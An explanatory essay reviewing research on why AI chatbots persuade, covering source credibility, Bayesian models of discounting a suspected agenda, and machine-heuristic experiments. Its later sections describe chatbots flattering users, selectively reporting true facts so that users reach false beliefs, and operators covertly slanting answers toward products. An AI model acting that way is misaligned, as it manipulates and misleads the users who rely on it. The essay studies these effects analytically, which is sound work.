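# Perceived lack of agenda and the persuasiveness of AI

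## Why people believe a speaker with nothing to gain

AI systems can change what people believe, and researchers disagree about why. One proposed explanation is perceived disinterest, the belief that a source has no stake in what the listener concludes. People tend to discount advice from someone who profits when they follow it, and a chatbot earns no salary or commission and has no obvious way to profit. Rival explanations attribute the persuasion to the arguments in a chatbot's answers, its apparent competence, or the effort it saves. The idea that disinterest persuades predates chatbots, and psychologists were already studying suspicion of a communicator's motives in the 1940s.

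Suppose a salesman recommends the more expensive of two laptops to a shopper, saying that it has a better battery and should last two years longer. He also earns a larger commission on it. At home, the shopper asks a chatbot the same question and gets the same recommendation for the same reasons. The shopper may well find the chatbot's answer easier to believe, although the evidence for it is no better. This is because either the laptop's quality or the commission could explain the salesman's answer, and the shopper cannot tell how much each contributed. When the chatbot gives the same answer, only the laptop's quality comes to mind as an explanation.

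### The parts of source credibility

Source credibility is how believable a listener finds a source. Listeners judge it by the source's expertise (whether it knows the subject), honesty (whether it says what it believes) and freedom from bias (whether its view of the subject is impartial).

A speaker can easily be knowledgeable, honest or impartial without being all three. A laptop salesman may know laptops thoroughly and lie about them. He may also believe everything he says and still be wrong in a predictable direction, despite his knowledge, because the manufacturer ran the only training course he attended. A neighbor with no stake in the sale may be honest and impartial but know nothing about batteries.

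Psychologists have often failed to distinguish bias from dishonesty. A Macmillan textbook, for example, describes a credible source as expert and trustworthy, and treats "trustworthy" and "unbiased" as near synonyms. In *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) distinguished a biased source, whose perception is skewed, from an untrustworthy one, which is dishonest. Two of their experiments clarified this distinction, and three studies then showed that perceived bias can lower both credibility and persuasion, beyond any effect of dishonesty, poor expertise or dislike.

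In research on sales talk, a shopper who detects an ulterior motive may conclude that the seller is lying, or only that the seller has too favorable a view of the product. Either conclusion can make the pitch less persuasive, as Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) argue in *Consuming Information from Sources Perceived as Biased versus Untrustworthy*. But if the source later switches sides, the two conclusions can differ in how surprising the switch is and how persuasive the new message is. A chatbot with no reason to lie can still be biased, though it is easy to assume otherwise.

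In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value hypothetical used cars based on estimates from the buyer's friends, the seller's friends and neutral examiners. They found that a source's bias had a larger effect when the source had more mechanical expertise.

### Experiments with human speakers

In the best-known early experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students in a history course at Yale University a booklet of four short articles. The articles covered whether antihistamines should be sold without a prescription, whether an atomic submarine was feasible, who was to blame for a steel shortage, and the future of movie theaters. The text of each article was the same in every booklet, but some booklets attributed it to a trusted source and others to a distrusted one. The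 submarine article, for instance, was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the students rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which about 1 percent rated trustworthy.

The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Among the 61 who attended every session, opinion moved toward the article in a net 23.0 percent of cases under trusted names and 6.6 percent under distrusted ones. The name affected whether students accepted the material but had no detectable effect on how well they learned it. The effect varied a lot by topic. For submarines the figures were 36 percent and zero, while for movie theaters a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

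Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of about 12 and 14 percent respectively. Researchers call the delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought students still remembered the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source, so they lost their reason for rejecting it. Some later researchers found the evidence unsatisfactory and the effect hard to obtain. If the effect is real, being suspicious while reading protects people only as long as they connect the message with its source.

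Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about motive. The sources differed in expertise as well as in what they had to gain, since a medical journal has more expertise than a pictorial magazine. The experiment also had no neutral baseline, such as a group that read the articles with no name attached or with a name that meant nothing to them. Hovland and Weiss attributed the gap mainly to rejection of the distrusted sources, and they wrote that only later research with a baseline could settle the point. If distrust makes a message less persuasive but trust adds nothing, then a chatbot that seems disinterested only avoids that loss, and its answers persuade about as well as the same words would with no name on them.

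More recent work gives some reason to doubt that trusting a source reliably affects people's opinions. In *When Do Sources Persuade?*, Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022) invented a news outlet, 24hr Nation, so that none of their roughly 2,500 American participants would already know it. Some participants read that the outlet had won an award for independence and met every standard of a media-rating body. Others read that it had won a mock award and severely violated basic standards, and a control group saw only its name and logo. The bad report cut trust by about half a point on a five-point scale, and both reports still had an effect about six days later.

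The outlet's reputation affected opinions less consistently. An editorial in favor of short-time work, a policy under which the state compensates employees for reduced hours, was not measurably more persuasive when the outlet had a good reputation, but conservative editorials on gun rights and trade protection were. On a five-point scale, the protectionist editorial moved readers who knew nothing about the outlet 0.18 points away from its position, and moved those who had read the favorable report on the outlet 0.38 points toward it. Surprisingly, the unfavorable report also seemed to help that editorial, though this effect was less robust. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess speculated that their reports might have made the outlet more familiar as well as changing its credibility.

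Walster and Festinger (1962) tried to test the effect of motive more directly. They took students on a tour of a psychology laboratory at Stanford University and let them listen in on graduate students talking in another room. The talk was a six-minute recording arguing that smoking does not cause lung cancer. Half of the visitors believed that the graduate students knew they had listeners, and half believed that they did not. A week later the visitors filled in what looked like an official medical survey. Those who thought they had overheard an unguarded conversation had moved further toward the speakers' view, presumably, according to the Macmillan textbook, because they had no reason to think that the speakers were altering what they said. The same textbook describes how advertisers exploit this by appearing to have no stake. They stage commercials as private conversations, and agencies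 pay writers to pose online as delighted customers, complete with deliberate typing errors.

If a listener merely overhears a speaker, the speaker isn't performing for him, but may still be biased. A graduate student who smokes, for example, might sincerely have talked himself into thinking cigarettes harmless. An argument against the speaker's own interest is better evidence, because it counts against both performance and bias. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) used a criminal as their speaker, and he was highly persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*. Criminals aren't known for honesty, but a criminal stands to lose from tougher policing, so self-interest cannot explain his argument. The most likely remaining explanation is that he has good reasons for it.

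Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) tested the reasoning behind such results in an experiment that Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change slowly and risk ruining the river for good. The description left readers neutral between the two. They then read part of a speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always took the environmental side. The experiment varied what participants were told about his earlier ties (to industry or to environmental groups) and his audience (company workers, or environmentalists and business owners who lived off tourism).

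When the candidate had an environmentalist past, readers judged him sincere but doubted that he saw the facts accurately, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. When he told a pro-environment audience what it wanted to hear, readers judged him insincere and doubted that he was saying what he really thought, which the researchers called a reporting bias. In both cases, readers found his position less valid and were less persuaded than when he spoke against his own background or his audience's views.

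Wood connects this pattern with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Under the discounting principle, a listener who can explain a statement by the speaker's bias attributes it less to the facts. Under the augmentation principle, a listener who hears a statement that runs against the speaker's bias infers that the facts were strong enough to overcome that bias. Wood also expected that a listener who finds the speaker's position extreme may not attribute it to the facts, whatever the speaker's interests.

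A speaker with nothing to gain falls between the two principles. Listeners can't explain the statement away as bias, but they also can't infer that the facts were strong enough to overcome one. An older result suggests that this middle position helps less than one might think. Koeske and Crano (1968), in Wood's summary, compared a speaker who took the side people expected with a control speaker about whom they had no expectations. The predictable speaker was slightly less credible but just as persuasive. This is only one study, and Wood complained that few experiments in this line had measured what listeners expected. If the result holds more widely, the large gains in persuasiveness go to people who argue against an obvious interest. A chatbot with no apparent interests is more like Koeske and Crano's control speaker than like the criminal who wants more police.

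### Why a listener may not look for a motive

Listeners often do not ask why a speaker is speaking, but all of this assumes that they do. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, described how people develop persuasion knowledge, or beliefs about others' attempts to influence them, and use those beliefs to resist. On this account, the buyer and seller in a purchase each have goals, and the buyer has a working theory of what the seller is trying to do.

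*Regulatory Focus and the Use of Persuasion Knowledge* explains that that theory includes beliefs about which tactics marketers use and how they affect people's minds. It helps people notice a persuasion attempt and respond in a way that serves their own goals. A shopper who hears that only two laptops are left in stock can recognize the tactic and take another day to decide. A warning alone also helps people resist persuasion. The Macmillan textbook cites a 1979 study by Petty and Cacioppo in which arguments on an issue people cared about were less convincing to those who knew in advance that someone meant to persuade them.

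People use persuasion knowledge only when something brings it to mind. The online notes *Persuasion and attitude change* summarize work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that two things affect whether people infer a persuasion motive: how readily such a motive comes to mind (its accessibility) and how much mental capacity they have to spare for thinking about it. In a shop, price tags and a salesman who walks over uninvited make the motive hard to miss. A chat window has no comparable cues. A shopper may have used the same window an hour earlier for help with a tax form, so a sales motive may not come to mind, and thinking about processor speeds and battery life may leave little capacity to consider one.

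Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. A person could have plenty of this knowledge and still have little to apply to an LLM, because they don't know how the company behind it makes money or who else can shape its answers. Some researchers suspect that people fill the gap with the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine is accurate and unbiased because it is a machine.

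Failing to look for a motive is a mistake only if there is one. A shopper who distrusts an impartial adviser rejects good advice, so it matters whether a chatbot's answers actually serve anyone's aims.

### Where an AI's agenda can sit

An agenda is an aim, other than informing the user, that a system's statements serve. The aim may belong to the system or to the people who build, run or pay for it. A system with no aims of its own can therefore still give answers that serve someone else's, just as a sales brochure serves the company that printed it.

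Whether an LLM can truly have aims of its own is contested. For a listener, the practical question is whether training has given the system a consistent tendency to steer conversations toward an outcome nobody asked for. If it has, the company's assurances are less reliable than usual, because the company may not know about the tendency either.

The company that trains an AI model wants revenue and a good reputation, and it has views about how governments should regulate it. It also decides which answers to reward in training. Its interests may be irrelevant to most questions about laptops, but they are much more relevant when a user asks which chatbot subscription is worth paying for, or whether AI companies need stricter laws.

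Often a business other than the model's developer, called the operator, runs the chatbot. A retailer can license a model, put its own name on it and add standing instructions that customers never see. The retailer might use those instructions to make the system favor laptops it needs to clear from its warehouse, or an advertiser might pay for its brand to come up first. Of the agendas that can influence a chatbot, this is the most like a salesman's commission. It resembles what Eagly, Wood and Chaiken called a reporting bias, because the system could have given a more impartial answer but outside pressure slanted the one it gave. The same model might give impartial advice on one website and slanted advice on another, so a user's good experience with the first is a poor guide to the second.

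Training text can also slant a model's answers without anyone intending it. If most of the laptop reviews in that text favor one brand, the model's answers may favor it too. This is source bias rather than an agenda, and its human counterpart is the knowledge bias of the mayoral candidate with an environmentalist past. It is hard to catch by asking about motives, because there may be none. Some of those reviews could, however, be the work of the paid writers who pose as delighted customers, in which case a manufacturer's sales effort reaches the shopper through a system that neither the manufacturer nor its agency runs.

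Finally, a chatbot may be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with and flatter its user. This can arise when training rewards the answers people rate highly, since people often like to hear that they are right. The candidate who told a green audience what it wanted to hear was under similar pressure, but a chatbot's audience is one person, who has usually just typed out what he or she thinks. Sycophancy can favor the expensive laptop for one shopper and the cheap one for the next, and the developer may still profit if contented users come back. It is also the hardest slant for users to notice. A shopper who already leans toward the expensive laptop gets an answer that agrees, doesn't feel pushed, and so has little reason to look for a motive.

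## How far a suspected motive should lower belief: a worked model

A shopper who suspects that an adviser has a motive should believe the adviser less. How much less depends on how likely the motive is and what the adviser would have said without it. Researchers need a standard for how much people should believe an adviser before they can call a chatbot's users too easily influenced, because the users may be trusting a good adviser as much as they should.

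### Correcting for a known bias

Birnbaum and Stegner compared expertise to the slope of a line and bias to its intercept. If a source's estimates of used-car values are plotted against the true values, an expert's estimates rise and fall with the true values, while a novice's hardly follow them. A biased source's estimates are all too high or too low by roughly the same amount. A mechanic who is the seller's friend might value every car $40 too high and still rank them all correctly. A buyer who knows about the friendship can subtract the $40 and keep most of the information.

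In five experiments, 181 students judged fair prices for used cars after seeing each car's standard "blue book" price, other people's estimates, or both. The people giving estimates ranged from an ordinary driver to an expert mechanic. The students treated a $500 estimate as worth about $502 if it came from a neutral source, $459 from the seller's friend and $538 from the buyer's friend.

Birnbaum and Stegner tested three accounts of how people make this correction. In the first, students combine all the information and then subtract a fixed amount for bias, so the source's expertise doesn't affect the correction. In the second, they treat bias as one more piece of information, which matters less as the source's expertise grows. In the third, they correct each estimate before combining it with the rest, so an expert's bias matters more because the expert's estimate does. Only the third account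 fitted the results. The students also gave a neutral expert's estimate about 1.6 times the weight of one from an equally expert friend of either side.

The students corrected less for a bias they shared. In the fifth experiment, they marked down estimates from the seller's friend by about $34 when they were advising the buyer, but only about $15 when they were advising the seller.

Birnbaum and Stegner told the students whose friend each source was. A chatbot's user usually has to guess whether there is any bias, and so can't simply subtract it.

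### Correcting for a motive that may not exist

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, can model this kind of doubt. It uses the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 4 multiplies the odds on the claim by four, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a shopper thinks it equally likely that the expensive laptop is or isn't the better buy, so her belief starts at 0.5. A disinterested adviser recommends it with probability 0.8 if it is the better buy and 0.2 if it isn't. An adviser with an agenda always recommends it. If *p* is the chance that this adviser has an agenda, the likelihood ratio of a recommendation is

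((1 − *p*) × 0.8 + *p*) / ((1 − *p*) × 0.2 + *p*)

If she is sure there is no agenda, the ratio is 4 and her belief should rise to 0.80. If *p* is 0.3, the ratio is 0.86/0.44, or about 1.95, and her belief should rise to 0.66. If *p* is 0.9, her belief should barely move, to 0.52. If an agenda is certain, the recommendation is no evidence about the laptop. *The Bottom Line*, an essay, makes the same point with a "clever arguer" who works for whichever of two box owners pays more. The arguer's written conclusion is evidence only of who made the higher bid.

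The middle case can be illustrated with 1,000 shoppers, half of whom should buy the expensive laptop. Of their advisers, 700 are disinterested and 300 have an agenda. The disinterested advisers recommend the laptop to 280 shoppers who should buy it and 70 who shouldn't. The advisers with an agenda recommend it to all 300 of their shoppers, 150 of whom should buy it. Altogether, 650 shoppers hear a recommendation, and it is right for 430 of them, or 66 percent.

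Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable and impartial the source is. If 30 percent of advisers have an agenda, a shopper with calibrated trust ends up at 0.66. A trusting shopper who never considers an agenda ends up at 0.80, and one who has heard too many warnings and puts *p* at 0.9 ends up at 0.52. Both are wrong by about 14 percentage points, in opposite directions. A warning that turned every trusting shopper into an over-warned one would make advisers much less persuasive without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. A drop in persuasion after a warning is therefore not enough to show that the warning helped.

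The table gives the shopper's belief after a recommendation from advisers with different levels of expertise, measured by how often they are right when they have no agenda.

| Chance of an agenda (*p*) | Right 60% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
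| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A 30 percent chance of an agenda lowers belief in a mediocre adviser's claim by about 5 points and in a perfect adviser's claim by 23. This pattern matches the intuitions of Birnbaum and Stegner's students.

Suspicion also limits how far belief can rise. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) derived the general form of this calculation, in which the listener averages over the possibilities that the source is reliable and that it isn't. They pointed out that a partly reliable source can change beliefs only so far, however strong its evidence. In the table, a shopper who puts the chance of an agenda at 30 percent should never let their belief rise above 0.77 on the adviser's word alone. If a chatbot's users have that much doubt about whom it serves, making it more knowledgeable can't remove this limit.

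In this model, an adviser with an agenda would never recommend the cheap laptop, so the shopper can trust that recommendation as much as she would trust a disinterested adviser's, whatever she suspected beforehand. This partly explains why the criminal who argued for tougher policing was so persuasive. But Kelley's augmentation principle predicts that such a speaker will be more persuasive than a disinterested one, whereas in the model he is only equally persuasive. To produce the larger effect, the model would need the added assumption that biased speakers change sides only when the evidence is overwhelming.

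### Choosing among true facts

So far the adviser has offered only a verdict. Chatbots usually give reasons too, and the reasons may all be true. Suppose there are ten relevant facts about the laptops, and five favor each laptop regardless of which is better. The adviser mentions three that favor the expensive one.

A shopper who thinks the three facts are a fair sample might judge each one twice as likely to come up if the expensive laptop is better than if it isn't. Three likelihood ratios of 2 multiply to 8, which raises her probability that it is better from 0.5 to 0.89. A shopper who knows that the adviser went looking for favorable facts should stay at 0.5, because the adviser could have found three whether or not it is better. Both shoppers heard the same true facts and differ only in what they believe about how the adviser chose them.

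Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives a similar example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* A coin favors either heads or tails by two to one, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky argues that the probability that the coin favors heads could then be almost anything, depending on why the speaker reported those flips.

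The calculation supports his claim. If the speaker picked the three flips before seeing the results, the probability that the coin is biased toward heads is 0.89. If the speaker reports every head and leaves out every tail, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 0.06. If the speaker wants to make the coin look biased toward heads, and reports three randomly chosen heads whenever there are at least three, the probability is 0.59.

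That last figure is above 0.5 because a coin that favors tails gives fewer than three heads about 30 percent of the time, and the speaker would then have been unable to report three. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) makes the same point about arguments in general, noting that for many false claims, even a clever arguer can't put together a convincing case. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed that belief should stay the same if a partisan's case is about as good as one would expect from evenly balanced evidence, rise if the case is better than that, and fall if it is worse. For example, a shopper who asks why the expensive laptop is better and gets three weak reasons has some evidence in favor of the cheap one.

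Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument. Someone who already knows the best points on his own side has no reason to assume there are more he hasn't heard, so the opponent's facts should count. Someone hearing about a subject for the first time, and from only one side, has more reason to be careful. People who ask chatbots questions are often in this second position, because they know little about the subject.

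In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to chatbots that flatter. They simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a user who follows Bayes' theorem perfectly. In each round, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot draws two facts that bear on the question and reports one. When sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports that opinion. The chatbot has no position of its own, and any false belief results from the feedback between it and the user.

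One version of the chatbot could make facts up, and another could report only true ones. The truthful version misled users less often, but it still made some of them 99 percent confident in something false, and did so more often as its replies became more sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies. These users went wrong much less often, but still more often than they would have with an impartial chatbot. The truthful version was more dangerous for them than the one that could invent facts, probably because selective reporting of true facts is harder to detect statistically than invention. So even an ideal reasoner who allows for selection can be badly misled in individual conversations.

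### How real listeners compare

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people weigh source and content together, as the theorem requires. They gave 97 students in South Wales short dialogues to read. In one example, a speaker says that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "excitingnews". The students thought a listener should be more convinced by fifty experiments than by one, and the number made more difference when the source was *Science*.

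In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates read an ad-style argument for an energy drink from either the same kind of email or a consumer watchdog. The source made a clear difference when the argument relied on endorsements from athletes. When the argument cited test results, the email changed beliefs about as much as the watchdog did. With only 20 students in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The result is still concerning because a spammer can invent test results as easily as endorsements.

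People sometimes go beyond discounting a source and take what it says as evidence for the opposite. Formal models differ in how they represent an unreliable source, as *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) explains. In a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, an unreliable source in effect chooses what to say at random, so listeners should ignore it. The adviser with an agenda is a variant of this source that always says the same thing, whatever the truth. In a rival model by Olsson and Angere, a source can also be "anti-reliable", meaning wrong more often than right, and listeners should then move toward the opposite of what it says.

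Collins and colleagues asked people how convincing a claim was before and after learning who made it. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.8 points on a ten-point scale, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. In a replication, the rise was 2.2 points and the drop was 1.7. A conference paper with the same title (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) lists the unreliable sources. They included an oven salesperson on commission and a five-year-old with a toy weather station, so the result mixes the effects of motive and ignorance. But if people respond to a salesperson on commission by believing the opposite, they are overcorrecting, because someone who praises every oven will praise the good ones too.

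Other participants rated the sources themselves. An expected claim made a source seem about half a point more reliable, and in one of two experiments a surprising claim made it seem less reliable. It is partly reasonable to judge a source this way. In the laptop example, 300 of the 650 recommendations came from advisers with an agenda, so hearing a recommendation should raise the shopper's suspicion from 30 percent to 46 percent. Her suspicion should rise to 62 percent if she had thought beforehand that the expensive laptop had only a 10 percent chance of being the better buy, but only to 37 percent if she had put that chance at 90 percent. Judging sources this way is also risky, because a chatbot can gain trust by repeating what its user already thinks, as a sycophantic one does.

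Evidence on whether people generally trust too much or too little is mixed. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research by Oktar and others in which an optimal Bayesian model best described how people allow for an adviser's motives. *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026) reports limits to people's reasoning about random and deliberately misleading clues. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite problem, in which people waste much of what they could learn from others. This evidence doesn't settle how people treat chatbots, but it gives no reason to assume that people will always err by trusting them too much.

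### Where the model is too simple

A suspected agenda should matter much less than it does in the table when listeners can easily check a claim. A shopper can look up a laptop's weight in a minute, and an adviser who expects her to do so has good reason to get it right, whatever his motives. Checking helps less when the adviser is selective about which facts he mentions, because every fact he gives can be true. She would have to look for the facts he left out.

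An agenda also rarely determines everything a source says. A salesman who wants repeat customers might recommend the expensive laptop to 90 percent of the people it suits and 50 percent of those it doesn't. His recommendation should raise a shopper's belief from 0.5 to 0.64, even if she is certain he earns a commission. That is almost the same as the 0.66 she should reach with an adviser who has a 30 percent chance of being completely unscrupulous. To decide how far to discount a source, a listener therefore needs to know how much its motive changes what it says, as well as whether it has one.

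## The view that AI persuades because it seems to want nothing

Some researchers think people are less guarded with a machine because they don't suspect it of wanting anything from them. On this view, a shopper might believe a chatbot and doubt a salesman even if she sees no difference in their reasons. She assumes that only the salesman has something to sell, so she considers the chatbot's reasons more fairly.

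On this view, the shopper sees that her answer comes from a machine and attributes no motive to it, because she doesn't think of machines as having wishes. So she doesn't use her persuasion knowledge, which would have helped her deal with a salesman. As a result, she does less counterarguing (thinking up objections to a message while taking it in), and her belief moves further than it would have if a person had told her the same thing.

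The view explains why identical words might persuade more when attributed to a machine than to a person, which the quality of the arguments can't explain. For example, people who dismiss experts as partisan might accept a correction from software that they would refuse from a scientist. But the view relies on a series of steps, any of which can fail. A shopper might think a chatbot impartial and still argue with it because she dislikes being corrected, or she might stop arguing and still find its case weak. Evidence for one step is therefore only weak evidence for the next.

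### Expert systems and the machine heuristic

The earliest evidence concerns expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying rules taken from human specialists. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, compared how 84 people saw advice from such a system and from a human adviser. When both gave the same arguments, people thought the expert system more objective and rational. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and took the form of if-then rules.

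Even this early experiment mixed perceived disinterest with perceived competence. "Objective" could mean that the system had no stake in the answer, but "rational" is a judgment about how well it reasoned. The result about production rules also suggests that people responded partly to advice that looked logical.

A few years later, S. Shyam Sundar and Clifford Nass told readers that either a computer or a human editor had selected some news stories. Readers rated the stories higher in quality when told a computer had picked them, but no more credible, likable or representative, according to Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*. In 2008 Sundar named the machine heuristic, which he described as the assumption that a story chosen by a machine must be "objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". Researchers later extended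 the idea from choosing news to writing it, and then to chatbots.

They have also measured it in different ways. Waddell asked people whether a news story written by an algorithm must be objective and whether it must be free of bias. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024), in *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, asked two representative samples of about 1,000 Germans how well the adjectives "unbiased", "objective", "error-free" and "accurate" described an AI performing a task. *Machine heuristic* (2024) used three surveys, with 1,129 participants in all, to develop a seven-item scale, and also identified six groups of labels that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

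Of those six groups, only "fair" is close to perceived disinterest, while "expert" and "efficient" describe competence. A person who believes that machines are good at their jobs could score high on the broader measures without having any view about whose interests the machines serve. Waddell's two statements fit better, but someone who agrees with both may never have thought about who owns the algorithm.

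### Less suspicion of slanted news

Many readers suspect journalists of taking sides. Partisans often see a report as slanted against them, which researchers call hostile media bias. Waddell cites an experiment by Cloudy, Banks and Bowman (2023) in which an AI byline on news about abortion reduced this perception of slant by making the source seem less biased.

An experiment by Liu and Wei (2019), also in Waddell's review, may be the best early evidence for the view. Participants read stories about refugees, LGBTQ issues and universal health care, attributed to outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. They rated the supposedly automated stories as more objective but credited human authors with more expertise. If participants had simply thought the machine was better at everything, they should have rated it higher on expertise too.

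In a 2019 experiment, Waddell found that an automated byline made political stories more credible by making them seem less biased. But according to NewsLab's summary, a byline shared by a human and a machine got the best results. This doesn't fully fit the view, since adding a human author should bring back the suspicion of an agenda. In a related study, a shared byline made news about fiscal policy seem less biased only to strong conservatives.

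Fact-checks are an even better test, because readers can easily dismiss one they dislike as the work of the other side. Won-Ki Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor showed people a false Twitter post that attacked either Democrats or Republicans over climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19, then a fact-check that refuted it and cited either human scientists or AI. *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, reports that participants showed partisan bias toward both kinds of fact-check, but less toward those that cited AI. Participants also put less trust in false stories that favored their own party after an AI fact-check refuted them.

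A study described by the Institute for Public Relations found something similar for motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether it helps one's own side. When people rated the credibility of fact-checks, labels crediting either AI or a crowd of users reduced motivated reasoning. Partisan bias remained when the label named human experts, or experts working with AI. Readers may see both AI and crowds as lacking a single agenda. The result supports the idea that disinterest matters, and suggests that its effect doesn't depend on a special belief about machines.

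Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 participants. They described some fact-checks as written by AI and others as written by humans and retrieved by AI. In some cases, Republicans saw fact-checks as less politically biased when they knew AI was involved. Fact-checks also helped people tell true claims from false ones, and this benefit persisted when people knew about the AI. But if suspicion of bias had made fact-checks less effective for Republicans, as this view implies, the benefit should have grown as suspicion fell.

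Other results are less favorable to the view. Waddell cites a meta-analysis of 12 experiments that found no overall difference in credibility between human and automated news. Readers may not notice bylines, so he tested this explanation with 820 Americans in July 2023. They read a story about the weather or the stock market, credited to either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Some versions added a contentious interpretation, such as that the heat was evidence of climate change or that President Biden's policies explained the market's rise. Waddell also told half of the readers in advance whether a human or an algorithm had written the story.

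Almost all readers who received that notice could say who the author was, compared with no more than 53 percent of those who didn't. But readers who knew about the algorithm didn't favor it. Overall, the human's stories were rated slightly more credible (5.24 against 5.04), and the gap appeared only among readers who had received the notice. Perceived bias was almost the same for both authors, even in the contentious versions. Average agreement with the machine heuristic was only 2.9 on a seven-point scale, so most of these readers apparently didn't hold the belief that is supposed to start the chain.

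*Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) found that belief in the machine heuristic mattered more than whether a source was labeled human or AI. The researchers showed 233 people a short tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the heuristic rated the source as more credible and less biased, but whether it was a human or a bot made no significant difference overall. A difference did appear among the strongest believers, though only in an analysis the researchers added afterward. Believers also rated human journalists better, which is odd for a belief about machines. They may simply be more trusting.

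### Weaker intentions, selfish or kind

Research on prices and offers is more relevant to motive. In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023) compared how customers respond to the same offer from an AI agent and from a human one. Customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy from the AI when the offer was worse than expected, but they responded more favorably to the human when it was better than expected.

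Garvey and colleagues explain both results by saying that people attribute weaker intentions to AI than to humans. A customer who gets a bad offer from a person may think the person selfish and punish him for it, perhaps by walking away. The customer is less likely to see selfishness in a bad offer from a machine, and so reacts more mildly. A machine that makes a generous offer also gets less credit, because customers don't think it was being kind. In their summary for marketers (2022), the researchers illustrate bad offers with an Uber passenger whose ride home suddenly costs three times as much as the ride out. They call the milder reaction to a machine a "blind spot" because a company can use it to get around customers' resistance to poor offers.

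Because of this symmetry, people don't discount a source without selfish intentions the way they discount a salesman, but the source also can't earn the extra credit they gave the criminal who argued for tougher policing.

The Uber example also shows that customers can overlook a company's motive even when it still applies. Uber benefits from a high fare whoever quotes it. Research on social media influencers suggests how customers might miss this. In *AI versus Human*, consumers saw AI influencers as "heteronomous", meaning that someone else directs them. This led consumers to think about the influencers' actions in concrete terms, without any larger intention behind them. For example, a viewer might think "it's listing the features of a face cream" without thinking "the manufacturer wants me to buy it".

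Garvey and colleagues also found that people see stronger intentions in more humanlike agents. In their example, a service robot with a body and a face got more credit for a good offer than a machine without them. A chatbot has no face, but it writes fluently and says "I". If that is enough to make it seem humanlike, people may suspect it of having stronger intentions than a pricing algorithm.

### Less pressure and less embarrassment

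Social reasons that have little to do with a machine's motives might also make people resist it less. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) presents two such mechanisms from earlier research alongside the machine heuristic, but the results of its own test went against them.

One mechanism is reactance, in which people become irritated and argue back when they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to decide. Earlier experiments found less reactance when the source gave fewer social cues. Since people respond less strongly to machines than to other people, they may feel less pushed by a chatbot and argue back less.

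The other mechanism is saving face. Politeness theory distinguishes people's desire for approval from their desire for autonomy, and a correction can threaten both. Someone who has told a friend that a vaccine is a plot can't back down without admitting he was wrong, so he may instead attack the friend's credibility and treat the conversation as a contest. People worry less about a computer's opinion of them, so they try less to manage the impression they make. Similarly, research on chatbots for mental health and alcohol counseling has found that users feel able to discuss stigmatized subjects without risking their reputations.

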